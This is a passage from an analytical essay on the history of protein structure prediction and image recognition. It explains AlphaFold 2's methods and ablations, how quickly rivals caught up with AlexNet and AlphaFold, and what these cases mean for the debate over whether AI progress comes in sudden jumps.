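Evolution gives a more direct clue. A program can search databases for related proteins in other species and line up their sequences, position by position, in a multiple sequence alignment. If two amino acids touch and a mutation replaces one with a smaller one, the protein may become less stable until another mutation makes the neighbour larger. Over millions of years the two positions tend to change together, so a program that finds such a pair can tentatively predict that they touch, even if they are far apart along the chain.

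Researchers tried this in the 1990s with simple correlations and had little success. One problem is that correlations spread. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also tend to change together, although they may be far apart. Statisticians can remove the part of the A–C correlation that comes from B:

direct correlation = (r_AC − r_AB × r_BC) ÷ √((1 − r_AB²) × (1 − r_BC²))

If A and C are connected only through B, and r_AB and r_BC are both 0.6, A and C will have a correlation of 0.36. The formula then correctly gives zero for their direct connection.

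From about 2011, several academic groups applied more elaborate versions of this idea to all positions at once. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* calls the result a substantial breakthrough, but the method needed many sequences. A protein of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs of positions, and each pair can hold 400 combinations of amino acids, so a program has to estimate almost two million frequencies. Most of the hard targets at CASP11, in 2014, had too few known relatives to estimate them, which is why scores barely rose until CASP12.

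### Borrowing from image recognition

The program now has a square table with one score for every pair of positions. The table resembles a picture. Real contacts form patterns in it, such as the diagonal line produced by two strands that lie side by side, so an isolated strong score is probably noise.

Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago trained a deep convolutional network to recognize such patterns and turn the raw scores into better contact predictions. The network used a design from image recognition that makes very deep networks easier to train. Others had similar ideas at about the same time, but AlQuraishi describes Xu's version as the first major one. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he calls Xu's 2016 paper the closest that protein structure prediction came to an "ImageNet moment", meaning the first time deep learning made a real difference to the field.

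If that comparison is right, the counterpart of AlexNet was an academic paper from four years before AlphaFold 2. Other groups responded quickly. AlQuraishi attributes the progress that DeepMind's rivals made at CASP13 to the widespread use of deep learning on coevolution data.

### The first AlphaFold

The next step was to predict distances. Contact prediction only classifies pairs of amino acids as within about 8 ångströms of each other or not, while distance prediction also distinguishes 10 ångströms from 20. Xu's group and DeepMind seem to have had this idea independently. Xu published a preprint a few weeks before the CASP13 results came out, and some people in the field expected him to win.

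Both networks gave a probability for each range of distances. Xu's program kept only the most likely range for each pair, but the first AlphaFold used all the probabilities to define an energy for every possible shape of the protein:

energy = − Σ log(P ÷ P₀), summed over all pairs of amino acids

Here P is the probability the network gave to the pair's distance in that shape, and P₀ is a baseline probability for the same distance. Suppose 8 ångströms is the most likely distance for two pairs, with a probability of 90% for one and 20% for the other. Xu's program would treat both guesses alike. In AlphaFold's formula, the energy rises steeply if the first pair moves away from 8 ångströms and only gently if the second does, so confident predictions have more influence.

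The program also predicted the angles at which the chain turns, as *Before and after AlphaFold2* describes, and then changed the chain's shape in small steps that lowered the combined energy. DeepMind had started with more conventional methods, including fragment assembly, and discovered only halfway through CASP13 that these small steps alone worked well enough to replace them.

Zhang and Xu each had half of the knowledge needed to rival the first AlphaFold: Zhang had a sophisticated folding program, and Xu had better distance information. AlQuraishi thought the field might have combined the two by CASP14. If so, the first AlphaFold achieved the field's next result one contest early.

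### Folding inside the network

In all of these programs, a network predicted contacts or distances and a separate procedure built the structure. This caused two problems. A chain of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairwise distances but only about 300 coordinates, so the predicted distances usually contradict each other. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that a physics-based program had to resolve these contradictions. The network was also trained only on the distances, so it got no feedback when a small error in them led to a badly wrong structure.

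An end-to-end network outputs the structure itself, so training can adjust every weight to improve the final result. The review *3 = 1 + 2* names AlQuraishi's recurrent geometric network (RGN) as the first end-to-end predictor of protein structure. It predicted the angles along the chain and built the whole protein in a single pass, within milliseconds, but it couldn't correct its mistakes. NEMO, a program by John Ingraham and colleagues, instead simulated a few hundred small movements of the chain.

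Neither program could compete with the best conventional ones. Both used much less evolutionary information from sequence alignments, which AlQuraishi later said may have been a strategic mistake. He also recalled that much of the pushback against his work arose because it skipped the usual search through many shapes. So no academic group had combined the strongest alignment methods with end-to-end folding.

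DeepMind's team went through a similar stage in private. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, describes it in his Nobel lecture slides, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (Jumper, 2024). He says that after the first AlphaFold, the team spent some time predicting structures without any evolutionary information. Doing so forced them to abandon their highly tuned older programs and work out how to build physics into a network. Around October 2018, they fed the first AlphaFold's distance predictions into a new network that produced structures directly. This combination scored about 2 points lower than the original program, but the team took it as strong evidence that the end-to-end approach would work.

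Jumper later estimated that AlphaFold 2 was about 30 points better than the first AlphaFold. If we count from October 2018 to the start of CASP14 in May 2020, the new approach improved by roughly 1.7 points a month. The crossover point, when it overtook the established approach, came somewhere in those 19 months. The new approach started out worse than the old one, as Christiano expects new approaches to do, but nobody outside DeepMind could see it catch up.

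### How AlphaFold 2 works

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives the full method. AlphaFold 2 first searches public databases for related sequences and lines them up. It also looks for known structures of related proteins, called templates, and uses up to four.

The network fills two tables from these inputs. The alignment table has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the protein. The pair table has an entry for every pair of positions. Each entry in either table is a list of numbers, and the network learns during training what to store there.

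The largest part of the network, the Evoformer, consists of 48 blocks that update both tables in turn. Much of the updating uses attention, a technique from language processing. For each entry, the network calculates how relevant other entries are and adds up their information, weighted by relevance. In the alignment table, it applies attention along each row, which relates positions within one protein, and down each column, which relates different species at one position. The pair table influences the row step, so two positions that already seem close together exchange more information.

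Information also passes from the alignment table to the pair table. In simplified form, the update is

update to pair (i, j) = average over all sequences s of (a_si × b_sj)

where a_si and b_sj are numbers that the network has calculated for positions i and j of sequence s. If we set a to 1 wherever position i holds one particular amino acid, b to 1 wherever position j holds another, and both to 0 everywhere else, the average is the frequency with which the two occur together. That is the basic ingredient of the older coevolution methods. AlphaFold 2 learns what to multiply, and it repeats the calculation in every block after refining the alignment table, while earlier programs did it once at the start.

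The pair table then has to become consistent with a real object in three dimensions. If i is 5 ångströms from k, and k is 5 ångströms from j, then i and j can't be more than 10 ångströms apart. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the two other sides of every triangle that contains it:

update to pair (i, j) = sum over all positions k of (a_ik × b_jk)

This time a and b come from the pair table. A protein of 300 amino acids has 27 million combinations of i, j and k, so the step takes a lot of computation. A second triangle update uses attention to do a similar job. The formulas allow impossible triangles, but they bring together the information needed to detect one, and the network learns to use that information during training. AlQuraishi admired this approach because several groups, including his own, had been trying to impose the geometric rule directly.

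After the Evoformer, the structure module places the amino acids in space. It treats each one as a small rigid triangle that can move and turn freely. All the triangles start at the same point, and the module moves them in eight rounds. It often breaks the chain as it does so, which helps a great deal because the network can correct one part of the protein without disturbing the rest. Jumper compared the first AlphaFold's chain to a robot arm with about 900 joints, where a small turn at one joint swings everything beyond it. At the end, a conventional physics program fixes small flaws in the chain, but it doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

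In each round, the module uses invariant point attention. For every amino acid, the network calculates a few points in space relative to that amino acid's position and orientation. Two amino acids exchange more information if their points lie close together. Rotating the whole protein doesn't change the distances between these points, so the network doesn't have to learn the same protein separately from every angle.

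During training, the program scores a prediction by lining up one predicted amino acid with its true position and orientation, then measuring how far every atom is from its true position. It repeats this for every amino acid and averages the distances, capping very large ones. Local details therefore affect the score even if the protein's overall arrangement is wrong.

The program then feeds its result back into the network and runs it again, up to three more times. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling, and it makes the network four times as deep, with 192 Evoformer blocks in all, without adding weights. To see how the prediction developed, they trained extra structure modules that converted the state after each block into a structure. For one bacterial transport protein, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, the coronavirus protein, the network rearranged the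 pieces several times and needed nearly its full depth.

AlphaFold 2 also learned from sequences whose structures nobody had measured, in two other ways. During training, the team hid or changed some of the letters in the alignment and had the network restore them, which taught it how the positions depend on each other. In self-distillation, the second method, the team trained a first network on known structures, used it to predict about 350,000 more, and kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of the examples from these predictions and one quarter from experiments. The team gave the new network only part of each alignment, so it couldn't easily reproduce the first network's answers and had to learn something more general.

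### What happened without each part

DeepMind's team retrained the network without some of its parts to find out which ones mattered. The 2021 paper shows most of these results only as a graph. Jumper later recalled how large some of the effects were in a Machine Learning Street Talk interview, *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), and in a talk to start-up founders, *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*. The team also tested the network without two large sequence databases, leaving them out one at a time and then together, without retraining. The paper gives exact figures for this test.

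| What the team removed | Loss in GDT_TS | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant point attention | 2 to 3 | Jumper's recollection |
| The full alignment, replaced by statistics on pairs of positions | 1 to 2 | Jumper's recollection |
| Invariant point attention and recycling together | 12 to 15 | Jumper's recollection |
| The BFD sequence database | 0.4 | The 2021 paper |
| The MGnify sequence database | 0.7 | The 2021 paper |
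| Both databases | 6.1 | The 2021 paper |

Invariant point attention contributed surprisingly little to AlphaFold 2's success. Networks that respect rotation were a popular research topic, and many readers had assumed that this part explained the result. Jumper thought the way the model's errors were scored was probably more important. Later work suggests that the structure module was replaceable. AlphaFold 3 (Abramson, 2024) replaces it with a different kind of module and uses only four blocks to process the alignment, but keeps 48 blocks for the pair table and changes little in how they work.

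Removing two parts at once did far more damage than removing either one. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi read the graph as showing that the network does almost as well without recycling, as long as it keeps invariant point attention. One of his readers disagreed and pointed to a large drop without recycling on one of the measures. But Jumper, too, described nearly all the single losses as small, so the loss of 12 to 15 points without both parts is probably much more than the sum of the two separate losses. Both parts let the network correct an early mistake, and it can apparently manage with either one. The same pattern holds for the databases, where the loss without both is more than five times the sum of the separate losses.

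Jumper said the team had solved most problems in two ways. If so, each test of a single part understates how much that part contributed, which is a problem for the claim in the commentary *Starting at Go* that the contributions of the different mechanisms largely add up to the whole. The tests still rule out any one part as the explanation for the jump, because even the largest loss covers only about half of the 30 points between the first AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2.

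AlphaFold 2 was therefore not "lumpy" in the sense of depending on a single great insight. Jumper compared it to a baseball team that scores with many medium hits instead of one or two home runs. Shulman's argument from the law of large numbers suggests that such progress should look smooth, and inside DeepMind it apparently did. It looked sudden from outside because one team made all the improvements and revealed them on the same day.

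### Ideas, engineering and computing power

Computing power is the weakest of the three usual explanations for DeepMind's lead. The 2021 paper gives a training time of about eleven days on 128 processor cores, which is less than AlQuraishi had understood in 2020, although the team had to train a first network before the final one. According to the paper, much of the large amount of computation used for predictions at CASP14 went into running the network repeatedly on different samples of the alignment and averaging the results, which the team later found made almost no difference. Without this averaging, one run on a protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on a single graphics card.

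Extra training data can't explain AlphaFold 2's lead over the first AlphaFold either. According to Jumper, both were trained on the same experimental structures, and the 2021 paper confirms that AlphaFold 2's training set stopped at April 2018, just before CASP13. Other groups had access to the same structures, and several also used the BFD sequence database.

Jumper's main evidence that ideas mattered is a test by AlQuraishi's laboratory, which trained a copy of AlphaFold 2 on a small part of the available structures. According to Jumper, the copy matched or beat the first AlphaFold with only 1% of the data, so the new ideas helped as much as having a hundred times more data. In the interview he also gave the numbers as roughly 15,000 structures out of 150,000, which would be 10%. Even a factor of ten would be large, since the public collection grows by only about 12,000 structures a year.

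These ideas went beyond adopting the latest kind of network. Jumper said that replacing the older convolutional networks with a standard transformer, the attention-based design behind modern language programs, gave about the same accuracy. At one stage the team's own network combined attention with convolutional layers, and it became more accurate when somebody removed the convolutional layers without replacing them. This is probably because convolution mainly combines neighbouring entries in a table. That suits photographs, but amino acids far apart along a chain can end up touching.

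AlQuraishi changed his mind on this point when he read the method. After CASP13 he had guessed that about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement came from simple, good ideas and half from sophisticated engineering. He expected to find that DeepMind had used computing power to get past problems that other groups would have had to solve cleverly. He concluded that "the truth appears to be almost exactly the opposite", and estimated that AlphaFold 2 contained enough new ideas for six or seven solid papers. He also thought universities would have needed at least five or six years to reach the same result. This is an informed guess with a wide margin of error, since he had first said ten years and a friend had said two.

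Good engineering often reduced the computation needed. For example, memory use grows roughly with the square of the sequence length, so the team trained the network mostly on pieces of 256 amino acids. The finished program could still predict proteins of more than 2,000. AlQuraishi expected universities to find this engineering skill harder to copy than the hardware.

Engineering also helped during the contest. In their account of CASP14, Jumper and colleagues describe a daily test of the whole system and a standard set of checks for each prediction. Through these checks, the team found a problem with nine targets, all parts of one very long viral protein. Separate predictions of the parts scored 67.4 on average. The team then searched for relatives of the full sequence, predicted the parts from the resulting alignment and used some of those predictions as templates for the whole protein,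 which raised the average to 85.4. Across all 92 targets, this adds about 1.8 points to AlphaFold 2's mean score, nearly as much as invariant point attention does.

Ideas, engineering and computing are harder to separate in the search for a design. Jumper said that a very successful machine learning researcher is wrong nine times out of ten, and that most of the computing goes to ideas that don't work. As an invented example, suppose that AlphaFold 2 needed 20 good ideas, that one idea in ten succeeds, and that each takes a week to test. A group that could run only one test at a time would need almost four years for the 200 tests, while a group that could run ten at a time would need about five months. Small tests can be much quicker, but the example shows how computing power can speed up the search.

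New ideas explain most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Engineering and computing power help explain how DeepMind found so many of those ideas within two years, though nobody outside the company can say how much of that speed came from hardware.

### Why universities and drug companies didn't get there first

Many of AlphaFold 2's components existed elsewhere, but the other groups lacked a single program that combined them all. Researchers at Facebook built a network that filled in missing letters in alignments at about the same time. AlQuraishi's group was working on networks that refine structures in three dimensions, and he thought that an earlier program by Ingraham had probably inspired invariant point attention. Baker's group also used templates at CASP14.

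The pressure on university researchers to publish under their own names, which AlQuraishi blamed, discourages such a combination. Someone with one of these ideas has good reason to publish it separately and move on, while combining seven takes years and produces one paper with many authors. AlQuraishi also wanted groups to share results within months, as is typical in machine learning, and had built a standard dataset so that people could compare methods between contests.

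Habit also played a part. According to AlQuraishi, the routine of predicting contacts and then running a complicated folding program was so entrenched that most people couldn't see it as unnecessary. DeepMind's researchers started from the same routine in 2018, but they could test the alternative quickly and drop the old method mid-contest.

His criticism of the drug companies was harsher. Some of them own private collections of crystal structures that rival or exceed the public one for certain families of proteins. He asked readers to imagine a drug company entering ImageNet and beating everyone while the technology companies hardly noticed. He thought this absurd because technology companies invest in basic research on problems close to their business and drug companies, in his view, do not.

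The comparison is less convincing for ImageNet in 2012, where Xerox lost to a university team. Investing in a problem evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will find the best approach. AlphaFold 2 also learned only from public structures, so it didn't need the drug companies' private collections. AlQuraishi's argument explains why these companies didn't compete, but it gives little reason to think they would have won.

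He also saw a drawback to DeepMind's approach. If the same research had taken ten years instead of four, he wrote, several laboratories would probably have developed and published the ideas one by one, along with others that DeepMind never thought of. CASP scores might then have risen steadily over several contests instead of jumping in one.

### Whether the approach was neglected

The description "long-neglected approach" fits AlexNet fairly well, but not AlphaFold 2. Researchers had applied neural networks to protein structure for decades, and once deep networks began to work, around 2016, the leading groups adopted them within one or two contests. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 replaced convolutional networks, by then the established method at CASP, much as AlexNet had replaced Fisher vectors at ImageNet in 2012.

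End-to-end prediction is a better candidate for a neglected approach. Only a few groups had tried it, and it performed worse than the older pipelines. But the first such programs appeared in 2018, so it had been unpopular for about two years, compared with about two decades for convolutional networks on photographs. It was also only one of AlphaFold 2's ingredients, and RGN and NEMO show that it wasn't enough on its own to win.

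Many groups were already using neural networks to predict structures, so by the criteria set earlier, CASP14 counts against the rare-approach version of the few-competitors hypothesis. A narrower definition of the approach, as end-to-end prediction from full alignments, would favor the hypothesis because DeepMind would have had almost no competitors. But that definition would have been hard to write down in 2019, when no successful example was public.

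The other ImageNet teams didn't use the July 2012 paper on dropout, which contained most of what they needed to know about AlexNet. The CASP groups were paying close attention to DeepMind and had copied much of the first AlphaFold, but they had no description of the second to work from. Even the talk DeepMind gave at the CASP14 conference, after winning, had so little detail that AlQuraishi complained it barely resembled a methods talk.

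## How long each lead lasted

Even if crowding doesn't prevent a jump, it may shorten the winner's lead, because more people are ready to copy the new method or work it out themselves. AlexNet's record lasted at most thirteen and a half months and AlphaFold 2's about two years, or one round of the contest in each case. But both winning teams published their methods, so these times mostly measure how fast rivals could copy them.

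### ImageNet in 2013

The classification task in 2013 used the same categories and photographs as in 2012, so the scores are comparable. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists 18 teams in that task. Sixteen of them used convolutional networks, compared with one team in six the year before. Nine beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%. Clarifai, a start-up, won with 11.7% using only the contest's own photographs.

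Some of these teams shared members. For example, Matthew Zeiler entered alone as Clarifai and also with Rob Fergus of New York University, who was on a third team with Yann LeCun. If we merge teams with members in common, the nine that beat AlexNet become seven groups, which is still a lot for one year. One of the seven was Andrew Howard, a consultant working alone.

The University of Amsterdam's team also entered a version that labelled the test photographs on an iPhone 5s, at two per second. Its error was 16.6%, almost the same as AlexNet's.

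ImageNet announced the 2013 results on 14 November 2013, thirteen and a half months after the 2012 deadline. That interval is an upper limit on how long AlexNet led, because a rival may have passed 16.4% months earlier without announcing it. The AlexNet team didn't enter in 2013, so its rivals only had to beat a year-old score. Nobody knows how much the same three people could have improved that score with another year's work.

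Most of the rivals openly built on AlexNet. Adobe's team based its program on the AlexNet paper, and the National University of Singapore's team, which came second, wrote "Thank Alex for sharing the core code". A team at Berkeley rebuilt the network as exactly as it could, leaving out only the random colour shifts, and got an error rate of 19.2%, compared with 18.2% for a single AlexNet. The team attributed the difference to the missing colour shifts.

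Seven of the sixteen teams that used convolutional networks still failed to reach 16.4%, and three of those had errors above 25%, hardly better than the Fisher vector programs of 2012. One of the three, from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, scored 26.2%. A team from the same institute won the contest in 2016.

Hand-designed features also kept improving. The Singapore team entered a version without any neural network, which got 22.4% error, nearly four points better than the best such program of 2012. Its main entry combined the old and new methods, as did Oxford's. Oxford's convolutional network alone got 17.7% and its Fisher vector program 23.1%, while the two together got 15.2%. So at least some of the established groups caught up partly by continuing to use their older methods alongside neural networks.

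The winner's margin shrank between 2012, when AlexNet's error was 37% lower than the runner-up's, and 2013, when Clarifai's was 9% lower than Singapore's. The increase in teams explains little of this. If improvements follow a normal distribution, going from six teams to eighteen narrows the expected lead by about a quarter, but the actual margin narrowed by about three quarters. The main cause was probably that nearly every team had switched to the same method.

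Localisation, where a program also has to mark the object's position, had only two entrants in 2013. LeCun and Fergus's team won with an error of 29.9%, beating the 34.2% that the AlexNet team had scored in 2012. Oxford came second with 46.4%, but it hadn't used the training labels that show where objects are, so the difference between the two entrants is weak evidence that small fields leave large gaps.

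### A single step or a steeper trend

AlexNet's effect on the record could have been a one-off step, after which the old pace resumed, or the start of a faster pace. The later contests distinguish the two fairly well. On a logarithmic scale, the progress made in one year is

fall in log error = ln(last year's best error ÷ this year's best error)

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Share of errors removed | Fall in log error |
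|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | 0.09 |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% | 0.45 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | 0.34 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | 0.56 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% | 0.63 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 16% | 0.18 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% | 0.28 |

The best error rate in 2015 was 3.57%. It would have been about 12.6% if progress after AlexNet had returned to its old pace, a fall of 0.09 a year in the natural log of the error rate. From 2012 to 2015 the log fell by an average of 0.51 a year, slightly more than the 0.45 fall with AlexNet.

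The other possibility, that the field switched to the faster pace after 2011 with no step, fits much better. The 2012 error would have been 15.5% at 0.51 a year, or 17.3% at 0.40, the average for the five years after AlexNet. AlexNet's 16.4% lies between these, so on this scale 2012 looks like an ordinary year of the new trend.

The evidence for a steeper trend is more mixed when measured in percentage points. The record error rate fell by 2.4 points in 2011, 9.4 in 2012, 4.7 in 2013, 5.0 in 2014 and 3.1 in 2015. The largest drop was AlexNet's, but each of the next three years still brought a larger drop than 2011. Percentage points are a poor guide to the later years, since no program could have removed another 9.4 points after 2014. Still, the conclusion that the trend became steeper relies partly on treating equal proportional cuts as equal progress.

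A change in the rate of progress matters more to a forecaster than a one-time jump of the same size. Someone who expected the old trend to continue from AlexNet's score would have been wrong by more each year until 2015. AI Impacts estimates that programs took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more to pass a practised one. AlexNet was the first ILSVRC entry to reach the untrained level. Microsoft's ResNet, the program that passed the practised level, had 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.

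The number of teams also grew as progress sped up. Russakovsky and colleagues count 36 teams across all tasks in 2014, up from 24 in 2013, and report that almost all of them used convolutional networks. A different organisation won the classification task each year from 2012 to 2015. Competition after 2012 coincided with rapid progress and narrow margins, but we can't tell how much of the speed came from the number of teams and how much from the new method having so much room to improve.

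### Catching up with AlphaFold from the outside

Groups working on protein structure prediction give better evidence about rediscovery, because DeepMind was slower to publish its methods than the AlexNet team. It presented the first AlphaFold at the CASP13 conference in December 2018 but published the full paper only in January 2020. By then David Baker's group had released trRosetta, a program that predicted the relative orientations of amino acids as well as their distances. It outperformed every earlier method, including the first AlphaFold, in tests on the CASP13 proteins. The structures were already public, so the tests were less demanding than a blind contest, but the result suggests that the first AlphaFold's lead lasted about a year.

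AlphaFold 2 was much harder to match. Baker's group tried again after CASP14 and described RoseTTAFold in June 2021, a month before DeepMind published its method. On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold was more accurate than AlphaFold 2's competitors had been, but less accurate than AlphaFold 2.

With RoseTTAFold, a leading academic group came close to AlphaFold 2 in under seven months, without its paper or code. But the group already knew that very high accuracy was possible, which helps a great deal in deciding what to work on, and it deliberately explored ideas related to those DeepMind had outlined at the conference.

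AlQuraishi estimated that universities were at least five or six years behind DeepMind, while a friend of his estimated two. RoseTTAFold seems to support the friend's estimate. But in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi argues that the improvement from trRosetta to RoseTTAFold is the wrong measure of academic progress. He would instead compare Baker's programs at CASP13 and CASP14, and he attributes much of even that improvement to the first AlphaFold.

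A rough calculation along these lines gives an answer close to his. On the hard targets, the other groups' best models at CASP14 were 4.5 points above the best of CASP13 and 18.1 points below AlphaFold 2. At that pace, the other groups would have needed about eight more years:

18.1 points ÷ (4.5 points ÷ 2 years) = 8.0 years

The CASP13 average includes the first AlphaFold's models, so it understates how fast the academic groups improved. AlQuraishi's comparison of the first AlphaFold with the runner-up implies that the best academic models of 2018 scored about 5 points lower. By that estimate, the other groups gained nearly 10 points in the next two years, and at that rate they would have needed a little under four more years to match AlphaFold 2.

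Neither figure is reliable, because progress could have slowed as scores neared their ceiling or sped up with a new idea. The shorter figure also reflects what the academics learned from the first AlphaFold. Still, both are longer than the friend's two years, and AlQuraishi's estimate lies between them.

### Copying with the code in hand

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method, code and trained weights in July 2021. Anyone could now run the program, so the gap between DeepMind and a university group using it disappeared at once. AlQuraishi, who reviewed the papers, writes that DeepMind had planned the release well before the RoseTTAFold preprint, although some people thought RoseTTAFold had forced it.

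The ability to build and improve AlphaFold 2 evidently spread more slowly than the ability to run it. DeepMind's release didn't include the training code, so AlQuraishi's laboratory and its partners wrote a trainable version, OpenFold, and trained it from scratch. They released it in June 2022, and its accuracy matched AlphaFold 2's. The work took a skilled group most of a year, even with a complete description, working code and the finished weights to compare against.

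DeepMind didn't enter CASP15 in 2022. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) found no single stand-out group, and most of the best groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way. Many of these groups concentrated on its input, searching for more related sequences and testing different alignments. Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved enormously across the field that year. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* attributes this directly to AlphaFold methods.

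By CASP16, two years later, DeepMind had lost its lead over other laboratories, but the leading groups were still building on its work. According to the same overview, the large majority of methods included some version of AlphaFold, and in most categories the best group did only slightly better than AlphaFold alone. A public server running AlphaFold 2, by then a four-year-old design, had the same median GDT_TS as AlphaFold 3 on single proteins, though it failed badly more often.

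Scores were close to the maximum, which explains part of this. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the overall fold of every target was predicted. The laboratory of Jianyi Yang, first author of the trRosetta paper, took the top three places, but it had little room to lead by more.

Predictions of protein complexes leave more room for improvement. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes over 30% of the targets as highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. The top groups significantly outperformed AlphaFold's default settings by choosing better alignments, modelling only part of a chain, and generating large numbers of structures to pick from. They improved how AlphaFold is used rather than introducing a different way of predicting structures.

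### AlphaFold 3 and the 2026 contest

AlphaFold 3 is an intermediate case. DeepMind published a detailed description in May 2024 but withheld the code until November, offering a web server with limited use instead. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September, and researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November. Both groups reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's on standard tests.

| DeepMind's program | What rivals had to work from | Rival program | Time taken |
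|---|---|---|---|
| First AlphaFold | Contest results and a talk | trRosetta, somewhat better | About 12 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | Contest results and a vague talk | RoseTTAFold, close but worse | Under 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | Full description, code and weights | OpenFold, equal | About 11 months after publication |
| AlphaFold 3 | Full description and a web server | Chai-1 and Boltz-1, about equal | 4 and 6 months |

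Rivals with more information did not always catch up faster. OpenFold took the longest relative to the information its builders had, perhaps because nobody needed it urgently while AlphaFold 2 was free. The groups that copied AlphaFold 3 also had years of experience with AlphaFold 2, and the companies among them had a commercial reason to hurry.

Other open programs followed. Voss (2026), in *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design*, dates OpenFold3's release to October 2025. The Center for the Study of Systems Biology at Georgia Tech reports that its AF3Complex significantly outperforms AlphaFold 3 on a large set of protein complexes. It also says that AF3Complex's models of nine CASP16 complexes would have ranked among the best there, although the center made those models after the contest.

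CASP lists 269 registered groups for its latest round, CASP17, which ended with a conference in Rome in late 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and complexes overall. The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best of their structures. The supercomputer centre supplied this information, and the report gives rankings without scores, so it does not show whether any group has moved clearly ahead.

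By then the organisers had turned the contest towards problems that AlphaFold didn't solve. CASP (2026) describes a performance plateau at CASP16 and lists targets such as RNA, proteins that change shape, and antibodies bound to other proteins. Randolph reported in August 2026, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that DeepMind had dissolved the team and that outside researchers had already reproduced and extended much of its work.

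*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that general-purpose coding agents can now predict protein structures reasonably well if they can search databases of sequences and known structures, but that their accuracy drops sharply without the databases. Like most of the catching up since 2021, their performance depends heavily on what other people have already published.

### What fast copying says about competition

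Both leads were short, but a short lead isn't good evidence that a field was crowded before the jump. The number of teams in the ImageNet classification task tripled in the year after AlexNet won, so many of the teams that overtook it entered because of the jump. It is fairer to look only at the five teams that AlexNet beat in 2012. Three came back in 2013, and two of them, Oxford and Amsterdam, beat AlexNet's 2012 score. The existing field could therefore catch up in a year, at least with AlexNet's paper to follow.

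Once published, a breakthrough can also lose its lead quickly in a field with few competitors. In the small field of computer Go, DeepMind described AlphaGo's self-taught successor in October 2017. About seven months later, in May 2018, Facebook had released ELF OpenGo, an open program that was based on the same method and beat top professional players. The thirteen-month lead at ImageNet is therefore weak evidence about the effect of crowding.

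For proteins, the quality of the best rival seems to have mattered more than the number of rivals. Collaborations led by Baker's group produced both trRosetta and RoseTTAFold, the two programs that came closest to matching DeepMind before it published. A field with only three laboratories of that standard might have caught up just as quickly as one with 97 groups. A larger field is more likely to include such a laboratory, but these cases can't show how much more likely.

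The teams in these contests also had reasons to publish. Academic researchers need papers, and CASP gives no recognition to groups that don't submit a description of their method. Such contests attract teams that intend to publish, so the leads they produce tend to be short. A company that kept both its method and its results private could hold a lead for much longer, and its rivals might not know there was anything to catch up with. AlQuraishi's five or six years is closer to an estimate of how long a private lead would last than the two years that passed before CASP15.

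Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that DeepMind launched to build on AlphaFold, may eventually provide a better test of how long a lead can last, because it keeps its newest prediction system private. Outsiders can compare their programs with the results the company chooses to release, but they can't copy its code or enter its system in CASP.

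## Does a new approach in a crowded field count for or against?

AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 are both evidence against the few-competitors hypothesis if we count everyone working on the task as a competitor. Other able teams were trying to lower top-5 error and raise GDT_TS, and the best score in each contest still improved faster than its earlier trend. But AlexNet seems to support the hypothesis if we count only teams using the winning approach, because its three-person team was the only one in the 2012 contest to train a convolutional network.

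Both counts of competitors are correct, but they are based on different definitions of the field. Anyone who defines the field after seeing the result can make almost any jump fit the hypothesis.

### An excuse for every jump

One participant in the online discussion of the 2021 debate objected to Christiano's view by pointing out that small startups sometimes succeed where large companies have failed. A defender could answer that nobody else was working on the startup's particular problem, but would then have to explain why that problem counts as the field, rather than software as a whole. The same difficulty arises with aeroplanes. Few people were building them in 1903, but more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships.

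The participant then imagined that advanced AI arrives abruptly, through some "Technology X" that a small group has invented. A defender could say that AI was a crowded field but Technology X wasn't, so the hypothesis was right. Somebody has to be the first to try any new approach, so a defender could give this answer for every jump that a new approach causes.

After the main debate, in the discussion between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about arguments for gradual change. He asked whether they amount to a theory that a coin always comes up heads on "Heady" occasions, and that only an obscure intuition can identify those occasions.

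Christiano doesn't seem to rely on the excuse himself. He wrote that it would surprise him if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing one on a task people care a lot about, though he accepted that it sometimes happens. In a discussion with Christiano and Cotra on 24 September 2021, Yudkowsky described 100 startups with $10 billion between them, one of which has only $100 million and finds an idea that makes computing ten times more efficient. Christiano called this a small amount of work. He compares the work needed to find an idea with all the work people have put into the problem, including work on other approaches.

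By this standard, both winning projects were small. The ILSVRC team lists for 2010 and 2011 contain 63 names, so AlexNet's team of three was about 5% as large as the group of earlier entrants. AlphaFold 2's staff cost about 6% as much as ten years of academic work on the problem, if the earlier guesses about salaries are roughly right. Both cases therefore count against Christiano if the boundary is drawn his way.

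### Uncrowded corners

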